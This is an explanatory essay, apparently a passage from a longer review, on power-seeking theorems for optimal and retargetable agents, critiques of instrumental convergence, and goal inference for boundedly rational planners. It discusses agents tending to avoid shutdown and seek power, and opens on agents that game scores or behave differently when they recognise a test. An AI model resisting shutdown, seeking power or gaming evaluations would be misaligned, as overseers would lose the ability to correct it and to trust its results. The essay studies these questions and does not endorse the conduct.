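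An agent's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Chen and colleagues found that parts of a model's written reasoning can have almost no effect on the move it chooses. A better test would separate the score from the task, for example by giving the agent a chance to finish the work when nothing will score it, or to raise its score when the work is impossible. Even then, an agent that recognised the test might behave the way it thought its developers wanted.

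## Power-seeking theorems and goal inference without the optimality assumption

Turner proved theorems about maximisers before he argued against building them. The theorems bear on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*, a common worry that advanced AI agents with very different goals might all try to stay switched on and gain control of their surroundings, because this helps with almost any goal. The theorems assumed perfect maximisers until Turner removed that assumption in 2022. Researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour have also tried to drop the assumption that people plan perfectly. Dropping the assumption of perfect planning barely changes the power-seeking result, but it can completely change which goals are inferred.

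### Optimal agents and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite set of states in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

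They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s onwards under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient. At a dead end, its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. If it can settle in any of n states, it gets the best of n draws, which averages n/(n + 1), or 2/3 for two states and 10/11 for ten.

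The main theorem, from the paper's 2021 version, covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. It compares two separate sets of possible end points, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. For any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its numbers to the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

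Shutdown is usually a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in several other states, most reassignments favour one of those, so an optimal agent tends to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, turning towards a ghost ends the game, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's score.

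Having more power isn't always optimal, however. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a position with three possible end points and another to a position with two of those three. With random rewards, the position with three has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3). But going there is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the extra end point is the best one.

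### Two doors and six goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to decision rules that don't maximise. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Door A leads to outcome a, and door B leads to a choice between b and c. The agent's utilities for the three outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The table gives the chance that it goes through door B under argmax, under softmax, and under a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 1.

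| Utilities of a, b, c | Argmax | Softmax, T = 1 | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 1, 2, 0 | 100% | 76% | 50% |
| 1, 0, 2 | 100% | 76% | 50% |
| 0, 2, 1 | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Argmax and softmax favour door B in four orders and door A in two. The satisficer favours door B in two orders and is indifferent in four.

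The proof works by swapping utilities. Start with an order that makes argmax favour door A, such as 2, 1, 0. Swapping the utilities of a and b gives 1, 2, 0, and swapping those of a and c gives 0, 1, 2. Both make it favour door B. The same swaps turn 2, 0, 1 into two more orders that favour door B, and all four are different. A rule is *retargetable* from A to B in n ways if every goal that makes it favour A can be turned into n goals that make it favour B, without any goal appearing twice. It follows that

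number of goals favouring B ≥ n × number of goals favouring A,

where the count covers every reassignment of the same utilities. Goals that leave the rule indifferent count for neither side, so the satisficer meets the condition with 2 ≥ 2 × 0. If door B led to 500 outcomes, n would be 500.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for argmax, argmin, softmax and satisficing. It also holds for taking the best of k options drawn at random, for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. It fails for a rule that always picks door A, because changing the goal doesn't change which door the rule picks.

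The result comes from symmetry and doesn't require the agent to pursue its goal well. A rule that responds only to utilities treats a, b and c alike, so over the six orders it picks each of them a third of the time on average. Since b and c are both behind door B, it goes through that door two-thirds of the time, as would someone choosing among the outcomes at random. At a temperature of 3, softmax favours door B in all six orders, even when a is the best outcome, because its choices are noisy and door B leads to two of the three outcomes.

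So replacing argmax with satisficing or sampling doesn't by itself remove the tendency to seek power. The result also complicates Wentworth's proposal to choose a goal for a retargetable search. If the search is also retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, most reassignments of a goal's utilities may lead to power-seeking, although researchers need only one goal that doesn't.

### What the theorem leaves open

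Counting goals gives a probability only if the goals are equally likely, and designers don't choose reward functions by randomly assigning utilities to outcomes. If they gave the highest utility to the outcome behind door A 90% of the time, an argmax agent would choose door A 90% of the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

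Turner also had doubts about applying the theorems to trained agents. In a footnote, he and Tadepalli admit that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a description of a trained agent's goals. Reward changes a network during training, but the trained agent may not try to obtain reward. The theorem applies only if different rewards produce agents that pursue different outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli present the claim that they do as speculation. If training produced much the same habits whatever the reward, it would be more like the rule that always picks door A.

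Whether a change of reward can redirect an agent also depends on how well the agent learns. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects treasure in a series of rooms. They argue that an early learning algorithm, DQN, was too poor at exploring to leave the first room, no matter which items earned a reward. An algorithm that explores further can find a sword several rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave. They expect more capable algorithms to be easier to redirect, and so to have stronger tendencies of this kind.

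An agent must also be able to find the outcomes that would give it power. Some lottery ticket will win, but a person who can't tell which one has no real power to win. In a similar example from Turner and colleagues, one position leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of those are each reached by only one of 10^(10^10) actions. An agent that knows which action leads to each outcome has more power in the position with three outcomes, while one that has only explored at random has more power in the position with two. A limited planner's power therefore depends on its candidate set.

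The candidate set can reverse the result. Suppose a quantilizer's base distribution assigns a probability of 90% to a and 5% each to b and c. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer chooses door A 100% of the time when a is worth 2, 90% when it is worth 1, and 80% when it is worth 0. Turner and Tadepalli's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a uniform base distribution. A planner may therefore seek little power only because most of the plans it considers are ordinary.

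### Gallow's objections

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the claim that power, money or technology would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Bostrom combines the two. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also treats the two claims separately. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

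Gallow then assumes that an agent's desires are random and asks which actions those desires would make rational. In a single decision between two options, neither is more likely to be preferred, however many outcomes each could have. In the doors example, suppose a coin toss decides between b and c after the agent goes through door B, so that the value of door B is the average of their utilities. Of the six orders, door A is better in two, door B is better in two, and they tie in two. Extra outcomes behind door B make it more likely to be preferred only if the agent can choose among them.

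With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If the agent's desires for different outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected utility of action A varies in proportion to

√(Σ P_A(w)²),

where P_A(w) is the probability that the action leads to outcome w. This is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. An action whose expected utility varies more is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. But this bias doesn't clearly favour survival or self-improvement. A highly disruptive agent may leave more to chance by surviving than by dying, and one that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards.

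Gallow does find biases towards actions that keep the agent's desires unchanged and actions that give it more choices later. He therefore accepts the basic tendency in the two-door example, but distinguishes having more choices from having more resources or power in the ordinary sense. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

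The theorems don't measure how strongly an agent seeks power, either. In the two-door example, an agent that slightly prefers door B counts the same as one that would do anything to reach it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which may seek power without destroying all their rivals.

### Misreading a failed plan

The theorems average over many possible goals. Someone trying to help a person has to work out that person's particular goal, usually from what they do. By Bayes' rule,

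P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal).

P(behaviour | goal) depends on how the observer thinks the person plans. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods, which infer reward functions from behaviour, often assume that people plan perfectly or are noisily optimal. A noisily optimal person knows how good each action is but sometimes picks a worse one. These choices are usually modelled with a softmax.

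Suppose a person in a locked building has one single-use key, and a spare lies in a corner. A coin is behind the first door, and a gem is behind a second door further on. Someone who wants the coin should open the first door at once, while someone who wants the gem should pick up the spare first. The person opens the first door without picking up the spare, walks past the coin and stops at the second door.

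Three observers initially consider the coin and the gem equally likely goals. The first assumes a perfect planner, and the second assumes a noisily optimal planner who makes the wrong move 1% of the time. The third assumes that 40% of people who want the gem think only one door ahead and so open the first door too early.

| Observer's assumption | Chance of the gem after the first door opens | Chance of the gem after the person passes the coin |
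|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 0% | Neither goal fits |
| Noisily optimal planner | 1% | 34% |
| Limited planner | 29% | 98% |

A noisily optimal planner who wanted the gem would hardly ever open the first door too early. Once they have used the key, they can't reach the gem, so taking the coin and walking on are equally useless, and the model assigns each a 50% chance. Walking on is therefore weaker evidence for the gem than it should be. The observer who allows for limited planning can explain both opening the door early and walking on with one mistake, and only this observer would be confident enough to bring the person another key.

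### Planning a little at a time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, turned this idea into a general method. They model a person as a planner that alternates between limited search and action:

1. Draw a random search budget, which is the largest number of states the planner will expand.
2. Search with a noisy version of A* until the budget runs out or the search reaches the goal.
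3. Follow the partial plan to the last state that the search selected.
4. Search again from there, or sooner if something unexpected happens.

This version of A* expands a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the state's estimated total cost and γ now stands for the amount of noise. Standard A* always expands the state with the lowest f. In most of the experiments, the budget averages 38 states. Like the model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to four-in-a-row players, this planner stops searching at a random point, but it can commit to several actions before it searches again.

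Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer goals with an algorithm called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*. It starts with a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a simulated planner pursuing it. After each observed action, it increases the weight of guesses that fit the action better. When a few guesses have most of the weight, it copies them and drops weak ones. It can also bring back an abandoned goal or revise a simulated plan from the point where it stopped matching the person's actions. The algorithm runs a new search only when a simulated plan runs out or no longer applies, so it doesn't need a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

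Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks. In the first, a taxi takes a passenger to a destination. In the others, an agent uses keys to reach one of three gems, stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, or attacks computer servers. They compared the algorithm with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, both of which assume a noisily optimal agent. One version learned the value of actions by sampling states at random. The other received the complete sequences of states in advance, which would be impossible in real use. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions.

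| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Noisily optimal, random states | Noisily optimal, states known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Lettered blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The limited-planner method clearly beat the random-state version on every task except the taxi. But on two tasks the random-state version did no better than guessing because it couldn't calculate good values for so many states, so its failure there is little evidence against the assumption of noisy optimality. The version with advance knowledge avoids this problem, and it ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planner method on all four tasks. The limited-planner method still gave the true goal a higher probability on three of the four, for example 61% compared with 42% in the gem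 task.

The clearest evidence that the planning assumption matters comes from a smaller test. Eight people watched ten sequences of moves in the gem task, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planner method and at 0.51 with those of the noisily optimal method with advance knowledge. In one sequence, the agent went back for a second key needed for the blue gem. People and the limited-planner method switched to blue, but the noisily optimal method continued to favour the yellow gem because it treated turning back as a random error.

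The limited-planner method also had an advantage in the main comparison, because the inefficient behaviour it was tested on came from its own model of planning. When tested on behaviour from five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task. It also chose from a short list of final goals, whereas people have countless possible goals and pursue subgoals along the way.

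Later models allow for more kinds of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds, confusing a goal with a similar one and carrying out an action incorrectly. The resulting model explained people's judgements of others better than the alternatives tested. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presented a model that infers both a person's goals and how much computation they do. It matched or outperformed noisily optimal models on navigation, communication and chess, and the amount of computation it inferred was related to chess players' skill.

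### Behaviour fits too many goals

All these models assume something about how people plan. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that some such assumption is unavoidable in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Let R be a person's reward function and p a planner that turns any reward function into behaviour. An explanation of the behaviour π is any pair for which

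p(R) = π.

Many pairs satisfy this. The person stuck at the second door might want the gem and plan badly. They might plan perfectly and want to do what they did, including getting stuck. They might want to avoid the gem and always choose the worst plan for that goal. Or they might want nothing and have a planner that produces this behaviour for every goal. More observations won't help us choose between these explanations, because each can fit everything the person would do in every situation.

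Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation can generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But a short addition to that description, such as "reward the person for doing exactly this", turns it into a strange explanation in which the person is a perfect planner who wanted to get stuck. Such explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one possible. The sensible explanation may even be more complex, because it also contains information about which actions were mistakes.

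The choice matters for anyone trying to help. If the person wants the gem, they need a key. If they wanted to get stuck, they need no help, and if they want to avoid the gem, a key could harm them.

One reply is to accept the theorem and state the missing assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this by limiting the possible goals and assuming a particular kind of search. "Getting stuck" isn't on their list of goals, so their algorithm can't infer it as a goal. But the assumptions have to be roughly right. In the block task, accuracy after three-quarters of the actions fell from 87% to 43% when the agent used a much cruder heuristic than the algorithm assumed. The researchers attribute part of this fall to the agent's more erratic behaviour.

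Another approach is to learn how a person plans by observing them on several tasks. If someone drives badly on every trip, losing a race is weak evidence that they wanted to lose. This assumes that their driving skill stays the same while their goals change. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the approximations needed to learn it reduced accuracy by more than learning improved it.

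People also manage to infer one another's goals. According to research that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, even 18-month-old children help adults whose plans have failed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because people may share assumptions about others' likely goals and mistakes. A machine could perhaps learn the same assumptions, though they may not hold for people with very different goals or ways of thinking.

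Researchers can also study the process that produces behaviour, which the theorem doesn't cover. But doing so for the Sokoban network still left its objective unclear.

### Predicting a choice and explaining one

The two-door example also shows why optimality matters much more for inferring goals than for predicting behaviour. Suppose again that all six rankings of the outcomes by utility are equally likely. One observer wants to predict whether an agent will go through door B. Another sees the agent go through door A and wants to know whether outcome a was its favourite.

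| Decision rule | Chance of door B | Chance that a is the favourite, given door A |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 66.7% | 100% |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Satisficer | 66.7% | 50% |
| Random choice of outcome | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Argmin | 66.7% | 0% |
| Always door A | 0% | 33.3% |

The first five rules give the same prediction because averaging over every goal cancels out their differences. An observer inferring one agent's goal can't cancel them this way. An observer who assumes argmax will be certain that a is the favourite, when the true chance is only 50% for a satisficer and zero for an agent that picks its worst outcome. The last rule shows that prediction also requires an assumption, though a weaker one than optimality. The agent must be able to reach the outcomes behind both doors and must not favour one door regardless of its goal.
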